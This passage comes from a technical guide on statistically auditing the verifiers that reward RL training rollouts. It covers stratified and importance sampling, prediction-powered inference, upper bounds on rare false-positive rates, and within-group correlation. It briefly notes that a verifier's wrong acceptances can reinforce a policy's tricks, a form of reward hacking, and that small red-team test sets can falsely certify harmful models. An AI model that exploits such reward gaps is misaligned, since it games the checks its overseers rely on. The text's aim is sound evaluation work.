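Each stratum contributes its own sampling error. The standard error of a share p estimated from n labels is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.81 percentage points for P and 1.26 for m. Multiplying each standard error by how much recall changes per small change in P or m gives its contribution to the error in recall. The multipliers are a(1 − a)m/D² for P and a(1 − a)P/D² for m, where D is the denominator of the recall formula. The same method works for the false-positive rate.

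| Source of error | Adds to standard error of recall | Adds to standard error of false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 labels on accepted outputs | 0.05 points | 0.55 points |
| 300 labels on rejected outputs | 1.66 points | 0.02 points |

Labels on rejected outputs account for 99.9% of the variance of the recall estimate, and labels on accepted outputs account for 99.9% of the variance of the false-positive rate estimate. Doubling the number of labelled accepted outputs would therefore barely improve the recall estimate. The approximate 95% intervals are 92.9% ± 3.3 percentage points for recall and 1.4% ± 1.1 points for the false-positive rate, although exact bounds would be more appropriate for a count as small as six.

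These formulas assume that labels are independent, but labels for rollouts from the same prompt are often correlated. If the reference answer to a problem is wrong, for example, the verifier may misjudge all eight rollouts for it. Survey statisticians account for this by dividing the number of labels by 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number of outputs per prompt and r is the correlation between their errors. With k = 8 and r = 0.5, 300 labels provide about as much information as 67 independent ones. Labelling at most one rollout per prompt in each stratum largely avoids this loss.

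### What the audit of 177 counterexamples shows

In a small real example, Zouak and colleagues audited 101 acceptances and 76 rejections and found two errors in each group, so P is 98.0% and m is 2.6%. The acceptance rate has to come from their benchmark results. The audited outputs came from three kinds of trained policy, and the checking programs accepted between 34% and 49% of each kind's answers on average. Weighting those rates by the number of audited outputs from each kind gives an acceptance rate of about 45%. The formulas then give a recall of 96.8% and a false-positive rate of 1.6%, whereas the raw counts would have given a recall of 98.0% and a false-positive rate of 2.6%. Any acceptance rate from 34% to 49% gives a recall between 95% and 97% and a false-positive rate between 1.0% and 1.9%.

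So the audit is good evidence that these programs are not grossly wrong in either direction, but it can't support much finer claims. Two errors in each stratum are too few to tell a false-positive rate of 1% from one of 3%, and only 15 of the outputs came from real analysis, which is too few to compare branches of mathematics. The sample also included none of the programs that gave rewards during training, because each theorem has its own checking program and all the audited outputs answer held-out problems. The result extends to those programs only because the same process produced both sets of programs.

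Two of the four disputed verdicts were acceptances. One accepted counterexample did not contradict the theorem's conclusion, and the other used a malformed field. The remaining two verdicts were wrong rejections, neither caused by a fault in the checking code. In one, the instructions to the policy showed `Matrix` where the program needed `sympy.Matrix`. In the other, the supposedly false statement was true, and the policy had correctly declined to give a counterexample. Both still count as false negatives for training because a correct output went unrewarded.

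The reader also counted several outputs as properly rejected when the mathematics was right and only the Python naming was wrong. Someone who cares only about the mathematics would count them as false negatives. Six such cases among the 76 would lower the estimated recall to about 88%, so this choice of definition could matter more than the sampling error.

### Dividing the labels among strata

Suppose an auditor has 600 labels to split between two strata, accepted and rejected outputs, and the estimate's variance is a sum of terms of the form c²σ²/n, one for each stratum. Here n is the number of labels in the stratum, σ is the standard deviation within it, and c is how strongly the estimate depends on it. For a yes-or-no label, σ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a yes. For a plain average, c is the stratum's share of all outputs. An extra label in a stratum reduces the variance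 by about c²σ²/n². At the best split, this reduction is the same in every stratum, since otherwise moving a label would lower the variance further. So n should be proportional to cσ, a rule called Neyman allocation after the statistician Jerzy Neyman.

The table gives the standard errors for the example with 100,000 rollouts.

| Labels on accepted / rejected outputs | Recall | False-positive rate | Youden's J |
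|---|---|---|---|
| 300 / 300 (equal) | 1.66 points | 0.55 points | 1.79 points |
| 240 / 360 (in proportion to size) | 1.52 | 0.62 | 1.68 |
| 19 / 581 (best for recall) | 1.21 | 2.19 | 2.69 |
| 581 / 19 (best for false-positive rate) | 6.60 | 0.40 | 6.69 |
| 159 / 441 (best for J) | 1.37 | 0.76 | 1.62 |

The extreme splits improve the estimate of one rate only slightly and make the estimate of the other much worse. Unless a project needs only one of the two rates, a split between the proportional split and the best split for J is a sensible default.

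Finer strata can improve the estimates further. An auditor can divide the accepted and rejected outputs by task, by difficulty (for example, how often the policy's other rollouts on the prompt pass), by the form of the answer, or by whether two verifiers disagree. The auditor still multiplies the fraction of correct outputs in each stratum by the stratum's size, sums the results separately for accepted and rejected strata, and puts the two totals into the precision and recall formulas.

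Suppose the checker could not extract an answer from 6,000 of the 60,000 rejected outputs, and 41% of those are correct, compared with 1% of the other 54,000. The overall share is still 5%. Splitting 300 labels between the two strata in proportion to size (30 and 270) estimates m as precisely as 430 labels without stratification. Neyman allocation (106 and 194) is as precise as 740 unstratified labels, and it reduces the standard error of recall from 1.66 points, for 300 unstratified labels, to 1.06. Stratifying would not improve precision if both strata had the same share of correct outputs.

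Stratifying can make an estimate worse if the labels are badly allocated. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) simulated audits of 8,000 answers by GPT-5.5 to multiple-choice questions, 80.54% of them correct. They divided the answers into strata by the model's stated confidence and repeated each audit 5,000 times. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points when every stratum got the same number of labels, 2.46 when the numbers were proportional to stratum size, and 2.41 under Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations. A simple random sample of 200, with no stratification, would have had an error of about 2.8 points. Equal allocation did worse than this because GPT-5.5 was confident about most answers, so most of the labels went to the few others.

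### Learning the allocation from a pilot

Neyman allocation needs the standard deviation in each stratum, which depends on the very shares the audit is meant to find. Choi and colleagues describe a two-stage version:

1. Label 10 random outputs in each stratum.
2. Estimate each stratum's share of correct outputs as (number correct + ½) / (10 + 1). The added ½ is a pseudo-count. Without it, a stratum with no correct outputs in the pilot would appear to have no variation and would get no more labels. With it, the estimated share is 4.5% and the standard deviation 0.21.
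3. Divide the remaining labels in proportion to (number of outputs left in the stratum) × (estimated standard deviation).
4. Count the pilot outputs as they are, and use the new labels alone to estimate the rest of the stratum.

Pooling all the labels in step 4 biases the estimate. Suppose 5% of a stratum is correct. If the pilot finds no correct outputs, the stratum gets few further labels, so the pilot's zero keeps a large weight in the average. If the pilot finds two, the stratum gets many further labels, which dilute the pilot's high share. On average the pooled share is too low, and in a rejected stratum this makes recall look too high. The unbiased method also has a drawback. It uses the pilot labels to guide the allocation, but in the estimate they count only for the outputs that were labeled, so 10 pilot labels in a stratum of 54,000 outputs contribute almost nothing.

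Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested whether a pilot is worth the labelling it requires. They used model outputs that people had already judged in full, so they could simulate an audit and compare its estimate with the true value. The data came from three sets of human preferences and from 19 question-answering systems, where people had judged whether the cited evidence supported each answer. For the baseline, they divided the outputs into ten strata by an automatic judge's score and labelled a quarter of the outputs, sampling from each stratum in proportion to its size.

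The pilot was usually not worthwhile. With the unbiased estimator, a learned allocation had a higher mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) than the baseline on all 19 systems. Pooling the labels did better than the baseline on 14 of them, but it had biases of up to 1.83 points, and its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time. An allocation halfway between the learned one and one based on the judge's scores did better on most of the question-answering systems, but on only one of eight preference comparisons.

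Using the judge's confidence in place of a pilot was risky because its effect on mean squared error, compared with proportional allocation, ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the judge rated every answer in its top stratum as almost certainly supported, so the rule cut that stratum from 25 labels to five. People had found only 77% of those answers supported. An auditor would make the same mistake by labeling too few of the outputs that a second model rates as wrong with high confidence.

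The dependable gain came from stratifying by score. On the preference data, sampling without score strata had between 1.07 and 1.62 times the mean squared error of the baseline, and nearly three times for one question-answering system. But too many strata can make the estimate worse. With 100 labels on one of the preference sets, five score bins per task type gave a better estimate than ten, which made 40 strata and left 30 of them with two labels each.

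Most of these experiments estimated shares that were not close to zero or one, so they had less to gain from optimizing the allocation of labels than an audit of a good verifier does. When errors are rare and concentrated in a few strata, as in the extraction example, Neyman allocation can clearly beat proportional allocation. An auditor needs a solid reason to expect such concentration, such as an earlier audit of the same verifier, and should still label a reasonable number of outputs in every large stratum in case that expectation is wrong.

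### Unequal probabilities and weights

Measuring recall takes many more labels when correct outputs are rare. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) shows that the variance of estimated recall under simple random sampling is R(1 − R)/(nε), where R is the recall, n the number of labels and ε the share of outputs that are correct. In the example, ε is 42.2%. For a policy that is right only 1% of the time, getting the same variance would take about 25,000 labels instead of 600. Sampling accepted and rejected outputs separately does not solve this. With a recall of 93%, only about one rejected output in 1,400 would be correct, so a sample of 300 would probably contain none.

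Importance sampling deals with this by giving each output its own chance of selection, usually based on a score such as a second model's estimate that the output is correct. If each draw picks output i with probability qᵢ from a pool of N, that output gets the weight wᵢ = 1/(Nqᵢ), so an output with half the usual chance counts double. Let A be 1 for an accepted output and 0 for a rejected one, and let C be 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one. Summing over the labelled outputs,

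precision ≈ Σ wAC / Σ wA

recall ≈ Σ wAC / Σ wC

F-measure ≈ Σ wAC / Σ w(αA + (1 − α)C).

An F-measure combines precision and recall into one score, with a weight α. Setting α to 1 gives precision, 0 gives recall, and ½ gives F1, their harmonic mean. Replacing C with 1 − C in the recall formula gives the false-positive rate. Estimates of these ratios are slightly biased in small samples but approach the true values as labels accumulate, if every output that affects the ratio has some chance of being selected.

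The best probabilities for drawing outputs to label depend on whether the target is precision or recall. *Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula from earlier work by Sawade and colleagues. For recall, the chance of drawing an output should be proportional to (1 − R)√c if the verifier accepted it and to R√c if the verifier rejected it, where R is the verifier's recall and c is the probability that the output is correct. If recall is 93%, a rejected output should be about 13 times as likely to be drawn as an accepted one with the same c. Among rejected outputs, one with a 36% probability of being correct should be six times as likely to be drawn as one with a 1% probability. For precision, the chance of drawing a rejected output should be zero.

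The formula requires R and c, which nobody knows in advance. Poms and colleagues start with a batch of ten labels and double the batch size each time. They use the labels from each batch to correct the scores that stand in for c, then update the sampling probabilities. On image categories that made up at most 0.1% of the data, this matched the accuracy of competing methods with fewer labels, in the best case only a tenth as many. With 100 labels, the variance of their F1 estimate was 0.005, a standard error of about seven points, which is remarkably small for such rare categories but too large for comparing two good verifiers. For rare categories they also sample only from the highest-scoring images, which lowers the variance but can miss positives that the model scored low. In a verifier audit, the missed positives would be the correct outputs that look most wrong, such as answers in an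 unusual form.

A single error with a large weight can move the recall estimate by several points. Suppose a second model's scores lead the auditor to use 280 labels on the 6,000 rejected outputs without an extracted answer and only 20 on the other 54,000. Each of those 20 labels then represents 2,700 outputs. Since 1% of the 54,000 are correct, there is an 82% chance that the auditor finds none of them and estimates recall at about 94.1%. If one of the 20 is correct, the estimate drops to 88.4%. The true recall is 92.9%. It is therefore sensible to cap the weights by giving every output a minimum chance of selection, and to report the largest weight along with the result.

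### Active testing

In active testing, a surrogate model that takes little compute predicts which outputs would be most informative to label, the auditor labels those outputs, and weights correct for the uneven selection. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) makes this practical for language models by showing that the surrogate can be smaller than the model under test, can learn from a few examples in its prompt, and needs no updating as labels arrive. The paper also provides a way to estimate the error from a single run, which matters because an auditor runs the procedure only once.

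Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) later adapted the method to models that write out whole answers, in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, but it did not beat uniform random sampling on any of four benchmarks. A better measure of the surrogate's uncertainty did not help. They attribute the failure to the weights, because an output that is hard for the larger model gets a small chance of selection and a huge weight when the surrogate is confident about it.

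Their replacement groups questions into five strata by how much a small model's ten answers to each question differ in meaning. One stratum contains the questions on which all ten answers agree, and the other four contain the rest. With 70 labels, this reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling, and on average it saved 22.9% of the labels. The number of labels allocated to each stratum is proportional to stratum size × (estimated standard deviation + 0.75). This allocation is cautious because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome is at most 0.5, so no stratum can have more than 1.67 times the sampling rate of another.

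Whether active methods appear to work depends on what they are compared with. Liu, Zou and colleagues tested an active method called RobustASI with a budget of 250 labels. It beat a version of itself that used uniform selection on 18 of the 19 question-answering systems, but it beat plain proportional sampling within score strata on only four. A simpler active method beat proportional sampling on seven. An auditor with a useful score should therefore try proportional sampling within score strata first.

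### Adding a second model's verdicts

Labels can also correct a second model instead of estimating the share of correct outputs directly. In prediction-powered inference, a judging model labels everything, people label a small random sample, and the difference between the two on that sample corrects the judge's overall average:

estimate = (judge's average over all outputs) + (average of gold label minus judge's label on the sample).

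Suppose a second judge passes 6.5% of the 60,000 rejected outputs. On the 300 that people labelled, the judge passes 7% and people pass 5%. The estimate of m is 6.5% + (5% − 7%) = 4.5%. The judge's errors do not bias this estimate, because the labelled sample is used to correct for them. The second judge has to be a different model from the verifier under audit, because the verifier gave every rejected output the same verdict, which cannot help distinguish the correct ones from the incorrect ones.

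A poor judge can make the estimate noisier than the human labels alone, so later versions multiply the judge's labels by a factor λ. The best λ approaches zero as the judge becomes less informative, and with that λ the variance never exceeds that of the human labels alone. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) applies the correction separately in each stratum, with its own λ, and puts more human labels where the judge's errors vary most. On a set of document summaries, 300 human labels combined with the judge's labels gave about as narrow an interval as 600 human labels would have given alone. When the strata were alike, the method did no better than the unstratified version. Its intervals are guaranteed to be valid only for large samples, which is a limitation when an audit finds only six errors.

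Strata and corrections largely use the same information from the judge, so a correction adds little once the outputs are stratified. After Liu, Zou and colleagues divided the outputs into ten strata by the judge's score, even the best possible linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1.0% to 5.3%.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased method can reduce the number of gold labels needed by more than half, however many outputs the judge labels. The reduction from such a correction depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's labels and the gold labels. With unlimited judge labels, an estimate with the same variance needs 1 − ρ² times as many gold labels as it would without the judge.

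To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model is right on 90% of outputs and the judge's verdicts match the gold labels at most 90% of the time. The judge must then wrongly reject at least as many correct outputs as it rightly rejects incorrect ones, so at best half of its rejections are right. Unless its verdicts are systematically backwards, ρ² is at most 0.44, and using the judge reduces the number of gold labels needed by a factor of at most 1.8. In experiments on two benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found that judges reduced this number by more than half only when the best current models judged much weaker ones.

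The same arithmetic applies within each stratum of a verifier audit. In the example, 95% of rejected outputs are incorrect, so a second judge must match the gold labels on more than 95% of them to halve the labels needed to estimate m. Among accepted outputs, it must match on more than 98%. Finding a judge that saves much labelling therefore gets harder as the verifier improves.

Choi and colleagues tested the older approach of measuring a judge's recall and false-positive rate on labelled outputs and using them to correct its acceptance rate. On the text benchmark, only six of 56 pairings of a judge with a model needed fewer human labels than direct random auditing, and on a benchmark with images none did. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, yet using it would have taken four times as many human labels as random auditing. The best pairing was GPT-5.5 judging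 the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, where each human label was as useful as 1.45 labels from random auditing. These comparisons favour the judge because they leave out the effort of finding enough correct and incorrect outputs to measure its error rates. Counting the judge's running costs, the six pairings saved money only if a human label cost more than a threshold that ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55.

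## How many labels it takes to bound a rare false-positive rate

A good verifier accepts wrong outputs so rarely that an audit may not find any false positives. The estimated standard error is then zero, even though the auditor can't be certain that the verifier never accepts a wrong output. To bound the false-positive rate, the auditor has to work out how high it could be without making a sample with no false positives improbable.

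### The zero-error case

Auditors usually report a one-sided 95% upper bound, calculated by a method that, over many repeated audits, would give a figure at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. The bound is one-sided because the auditor only needs to rule out high error rates.

Suppose the verifier errs at rate p and the auditor labels n independent outputs. Each output is free of error with probability 1 − p, so the whole sample is clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The bound is the p at which this probability falls to 5%:

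(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. Drug-safety researchers use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. If 300 labels reveal no false positives, the true rate is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence.

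The table gives the number of labels that will support each bound, depending on how many errors the sample contains.

| Errors found | Rate at most 5% | At most 1% | At most 0.1% | At most 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | about 4,740 | about 47,400 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | about 6,290 | about 63,000 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 | about 7,750 | about 77,500 |

Auditors have to choose the sample size in advance. If an auditor plans 299 labels, finds one error and carries on to 473, a verifier with a true error rate of 1% gets two chances to pass, and it passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. (Audits that look at the results repeatedly during a run need their own methods, which come under the fourth view.)

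A plan that allows no errors also often rejects good verifiers. A verifier with a true rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would fail 78% of the time because the sample of 299 labels would contain at least one error. To give that verifier an 80% chance of passing, the auditor needs about 1,940 labels and a rule that allows up to 12 errors.

These figures also assume that the labeller catches every wrong output. If the labeller catches only half, the bound from a clean sample doubles to 6/n.

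### When the sample contains a few errors

The Clopper-Pearson method extends this reasoning to any number of errors. If the auditor finds x errors in n labels, the upper bound is the p at which the probability of finding x or fewer falls to 5%:

Σ (from k = 0 to x) C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k) = 0.05.

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from n. The solution is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x, which a spreadsheet can compute. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version, which splits the 5% equally between the lower and upper limits. Its upper limit for a clean sample is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n, so an audit report needs to state which version it used.

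The textbook interval is the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It fails near zero because it computes the standard error from the observed share, which may be zero by luck. The Wilson interval avoids this by testing each candidate rate against its own standard error and keeping the rates that lie within 1.96 of them from the observed share. With s for the observed share and z = 1.96, its limits are

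(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Here are the three two-sided 95% intervals for a sample of 300.

| Errors in 300 labels | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.26% | 0% to 1.22% |
| 1 | −0.32% to 0.99% | 0.06% to 1.86% | 0.01% to 1.84% |
| 6 | 0.42% to 3.58% | 0.92% to 4.29% | 0.74% to 4.30% |

If the true false-positive rate is 0.1%, a sample of 300 contains no false positives 74% of the time, and the textbook 95% interval is then 0% to 0%. The interval therefore misses the true rate at least 74% of the time, rather than the intended 5%.

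Wilson intervals work well for describing a result. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), for instance, two people checked 50 decisions by a model that had been looking for wrong answer keys in cybersecurity benchmarks. They confirmed 46 of the decisions, and the paper gives a Wilson interval of 81.2% to 96.8%. The textbook interval would be 84.5% to 99.5%. (The 50 were a stratified sample, so strictly the interval describes that mix of decisions.)

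Clopper-Pearson is safer for certifying a low rate because it guarantees its confidence level for every sample size and every true rate, though its bounds are often a little wider than necessary. A one-sided Wilson bound would certify a rate of 1% from 268 clean labels, but a verifier with exactly that rate would pass such an audit 6.8% of the time.

In the earlier example of 100,000 rollouts, the auditor found 6 wrong outputs among 300 accepted ones. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the share of accepted outputs that are wrong is 3.9%, or about 1,560 of the 40,000 accepted. With 57,000 incorrect outputs among the rejected ones, the false-positive rate could be as high as 2.7%, nearly twice the estimate of 1.4%.

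### Which outputs to count

A false-positive rate is the share of incorrect outputs that the verifier accepts, so only labels on incorrect outputs count towards the 2,995 needed to bound it at 0.1%. If 60% of outputs are incorrect, an auditor who labels a random sample needs about 5,000 labels (2,995/0.6) to find 2,995 incorrect outputs.

Labelling only accepted outputs takes far fewer. Let a be the acceptance rate, w the share of all outputs that are incorrect, and e the share of accepted outputs that are incorrect. Wrong acceptances make up a × e of all outputs, so

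false-positive rate = a × e / w.

For the false-positive rate to be at most 0.1%, e, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, must be at most 0.001 × 0.6/0.4 = 0.15%. By the rule of three, showing this takes labeling 3/0.0015 = 2,000 accepted outputs and finding none wrong. This is the same evidence as before, because a random sample of 5,000 outputs contains about 2,000 accepted ones, and only those could include a wrong acceptance.

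The saving depends on the fraction of outputs the verifier accepts. The next table assumes that every rejected output is incorrect and nearly every accepted one is correct.

| Acceptance rate | Random labels to bound the false-positive rate at 0.1% | Labels on accepted outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 3,150 | about 160 |
| 40% | about 5,000 | about 2,000 |
| 90% | about 30,000 | about 27,000 |

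The last row requires many labels because the strong policy produces few incorrect outputs, so at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, only one accepted output in 9,000 is wrong. Establishing a precision of 99.9% takes 2,995 labeled accepted outputs with no false positives among them, whatever the acceptance rate.

The shortcut requires knowing w, the share of all outputs that are incorrect, and labels on accepted outputs provide almost no information about it. With 60% of outputs rejected, w is close to 60% only if nearly all the rejected outputs are incorrect. If half of them were correct, w would be about 30%, and the same 2,000 clean labels would bound the false-positive rate at 0.2% instead of 0.1%. The auditor should therefore label a few rejected outputs too. If 59 of them, drawn at random, are all incorrect, then at most 5% of rejected outputs are correct, w is at least 57%, and the bound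 rises only to 0.105%. The bounds from the accepted and rejected samples each have 95% confidence, so they hold together with at least 90% confidence. An auditor who wants 95% for both together needs more than 95% confidence in each.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove how far any audit of this type can be shortened. They study the mirror image of the problem, a search filter that may wrongly exclude relevant documents, where the errors can lie only among the excluded items. They show first that labels from the other pool cannot bound the errors at all. Their second result concerns an audit of a pool of N items that has to rule out m or more errors. It must be wrong with probability at most δ, and it must pass an error-free pool with probability at least 1 − β. On an error-free pool, such an audit has to label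 at least

(1 − β − δ) × N/m

items on average, even if it chooses each item in the light of the previous labels. The proof imagines m errors planted at random. An audit that inspects too few items would usually miss all of them, see exactly what it would have seen in an error-free pool, and pass.

A run of a million rollouts with a 40% acceptance rate produces 400,000 accepted outputs. If 600,000 of the million outputs are incorrect, a false-positive rate of 0.1% puts 600 errors among the accepted ones. With β and δ both at 5%, the minimum is 600 labels, while plain random sampling takes about 2,000. So no selection method can reduce the number of labels by more than a factor of about 3.3 unless the auditor assumes something about where the errors are, such as that a second model's scores can reliably find them.

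Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also require that the auditor fix the system under test before looking at the labels. If a developer finds an error, repairs the verifier and reuses the same sample, the bound is no longer valid, because the repair was made to fit that sample. Tuning a threshold on the sample invalidates the bound for the same reason. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, let a judging model withhold its verdict when it is uncertain, and use the Clopper-Pearson bound to find a confidence threshold that keeps errors low among the verdicts it gives. Because their search tries many thresholds, they also report a stricter version that divides the 5% by the number tried. With 100 candidate thresholds, bounding the error rate at 1% takes 757 clean labels instead of 299.

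### What a rare rate means over a training run

At a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, a run of a million rollouts with 600,000 incorrect ones would still reward about 60 wrong outputs. Showing that the rate is no higher than this takes about 20,000 labelled accepted outputs, with no false positives among them. At two hours each, the average that engineers spent on each flagged task in SWE-Bench Pro, the labelling would take 40,000 hours. Maths answers are much quicker to check, but few projects will label 20,000 outputs by hand.

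A bound on the false-positive rate does not show how much 60 wrong rewards matter, which depends on which prompts they fall on and whether they reward the same behaviour. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. In a group of eight rollouts, a wrong acceptance gets an advantage of about 2.6 if the verifier rejects the other seven, but only about 0.4 if it accepts six of them. Wrong acceptances are therefore reinforced most strongly on hard prompts. Sixty unrelated mistakes would probably have little effect among 400,000 other rewards, but sixty rewards for the same trick would all reinforce that trick.

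### False certification

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines what happens when people claim more from a clean sample than its size supports. A red-team evaluation uses a set of test prompts to try to provoke harmful outputs from a model. Kaur calls it "false certification" when a model with a harm rate worth worrying about produces no harmful output in the test. If the harm rate is p and the test has n prompts, this happens with probability (1 − p)^n, the same expression as in the rule of three.

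A model that responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 would get through all 313 prompts in the safety benchmark StrongREJECT without a harmful response 73.1% of the time. The figure is 59.4% for the 520 prompts in AdvBench and 12.2% for the 2,100 prompts in the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviews. Similarly, an audit of 313 incorrect outputs would usually find no false positives from a verifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, even though that rate would produce 600 wrong rewards over the run above.

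The 73.1% is the chance that a bad system passes. The chance that a system that passed is bad also depends on how likely it was to be bad before the test. Kaur handles this with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if the system is bad divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. If a false-positive rate of 0.1% is bad and 0.05% is acceptable, a clean run of 520 gives a ratio of 0.77, so even odds that the system is bad fall only to 0.77 to 1. At rates of 1% and 0.5%, the same run lowers the odds by a factor of nearly 14.

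Kaur also calculates that if trusting a bad system is 100 times as harmful as needlessly delaying a good one, and the two are equally likely at the start, the likelihood ratio of bad to good must fall to 0.01 before the system is trusted. That takes 915 clean trials when the bad rate is 1% and 9,204 when it is 0.1%, about three times as many as the rule of three requires. These counts assume the acceptable rate is half the bad rate, and an acceptable rate closer to the bad one would require more trials.

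Small tests that find no events are still worth reporting, as Kaur argues against critics who dismiss them. Zero events in 520 trials support an upper bound of 0.57%, but it is a mistake to present them as evidence about rates far below that. Comparing two systems takes more trials than bounding the rate of one. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability takes 3,679 trials of each system, while bounding one system's rate at 1% takes 299. A developer therefore needs a much bigger audit to show that a new verifier has half the false positives of the old one than to show that it is good enough, at least if each verifier is tested on its own sample.

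### Eight rollouts are not eight independent labels

All these calculations assume independent labels, but labels from whole groups of rollouts are not independent. To correct for this, the auditor divides the number of labels by the design effect, 1 + (k − 1)r, which requires a realistic value of r.

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) estimates the within-group correlation r at 0.53, with a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.56. The estimate uses eight rollouts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model for each of 24,998 mathematics prompts. The design effect is then 1 + 7 × 0.53 = 4.71, so a group of eight rollouts is equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and 2,000 labels are equivalent to about 425.

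Xin computed the 0.53 correlation from rule-based checkers' verdicts against reference answers. It does not measure wrong acceptances, because without human labels a checker's mistakes are hard to separate from wrong rollouts, and because rule-based checkers in mathematics make most of their errors by rejecting correct answers. The correlation ranged from about zero for answers with units written in text to 0.69 for square roots. A partial run with a 7-billion-parameter model gave 0.66 overall.

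Xin warns that shared difficulty may explain part of the correlation, since all eight rollouts on a hard prompt are likely to fail together. This matters for theories of training that assume errors are independent once the prompt is fixed, but not for an auditor who labels whole groups, because clustered errors reduce the effective sample size whatever their cause. The auditor needs to know the correlation among wrong acceptances for the verifier under audit, which can be estimated only from the audit's own labels.

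Kaur advises against putting the reduced sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which is defined for a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends a model that represents the clustering directly. One such model, the beta-binomial, gives each prompt its own error rate drawn from a beta distribution. The table shows the results of several methods for 2,000 accepted rollouts with no errors found.

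| How the auditor obtained and treated 2,000 clean labels | Upper bound on the share of accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|
| One rollout from each of 2,000 prompts | 0.15% |
| Eight from each of 250 prompts, wrongly treated as independent | 0.15% |
| Eight from each of 250 prompts, beta-binomial with r = 0.53 | 0.46% |
| Eight from each of 250 prompts, rule of three with 425 labels | 0.70% |
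| Eight from each of 250 prompts, each prompt counted once | 1.2% |

The last row needs no estimate of r. If none of 250 sampled prompts has a wrong acceptance among its eight rollouts, at most 1.2% of all prompts do, and the share of wrong outputs can't be higher than that.

### One broken task behind a good average

Even with independent labels, a verifier can meet a bound on the overall false-positive rate and still accept every output on one task. Suppose a run has 10,000 programming tasks with 100 rollouts each, and the tests for one task pass any program. If the policy never solves that task, the verifier rewards 100 wrong outputs. If the run produces 600,000 incorrect outputs in total, this is a false-positive rate of 0.017%, well within a bound of 0.1%. A random sample of 2,000 from the 400,000 accepted outputs would include none from that task 61% of the time. Because every output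 on that task earns the same reward, the policy learns nothing from it. If only some wrong programs passed, the policy would learn to write those.

Bounding the false-positive rate of every task separately is impractical by labelling alone. Bounding one task's rate at 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 incorrect outputs, none of which the verifier accepts. For 1,000 tasks, 95% confidence that all the bounds hold takes 193 such outputs per task, or 193,000 in total, because the 5% chance of error is shared across all the tasks.

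Concentration also makes errors easier to fix, because repairing a few tasks can remove much of the error. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhang eliminated about half of the wrong acceptances in a set of programming problems by repairing the 18 worst test suites. An auditor who finds one wrong acceptance should therefore check other outputs for the same task before assuming the error is random. Those extra labels do not belong in the estimate of the overall rate unless they are weighted.

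### Rates too low for plain sampling

Researchers who study rare harmful outputs have developed methods for estimating probabilities far below one in 10,000. Most of these methods assume that software can recognise the event. Recognising a verifier's wrong acceptance takes a gold label, so the methods mainly reduce the number of outputs to generate, and generation is seldom the main expense. They fit best where the output is wrong by construction, such as an empty answer that a judging model approves.

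*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two ways to estimate how often a small model produces a rare output. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then weights them to correct for the search. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's scores for possible next words and estimates the rare output's probability from the tail. Both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

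*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examines where these approaches fail for events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest events, importance sampling often found no input that produced the event and returned an estimate of zero. It also needs the exact probability of each input. The main extrapolation method splits the model's internal activations into two components and recombines them as if they were independent, which they are not, and it tends to overestimate the probability.

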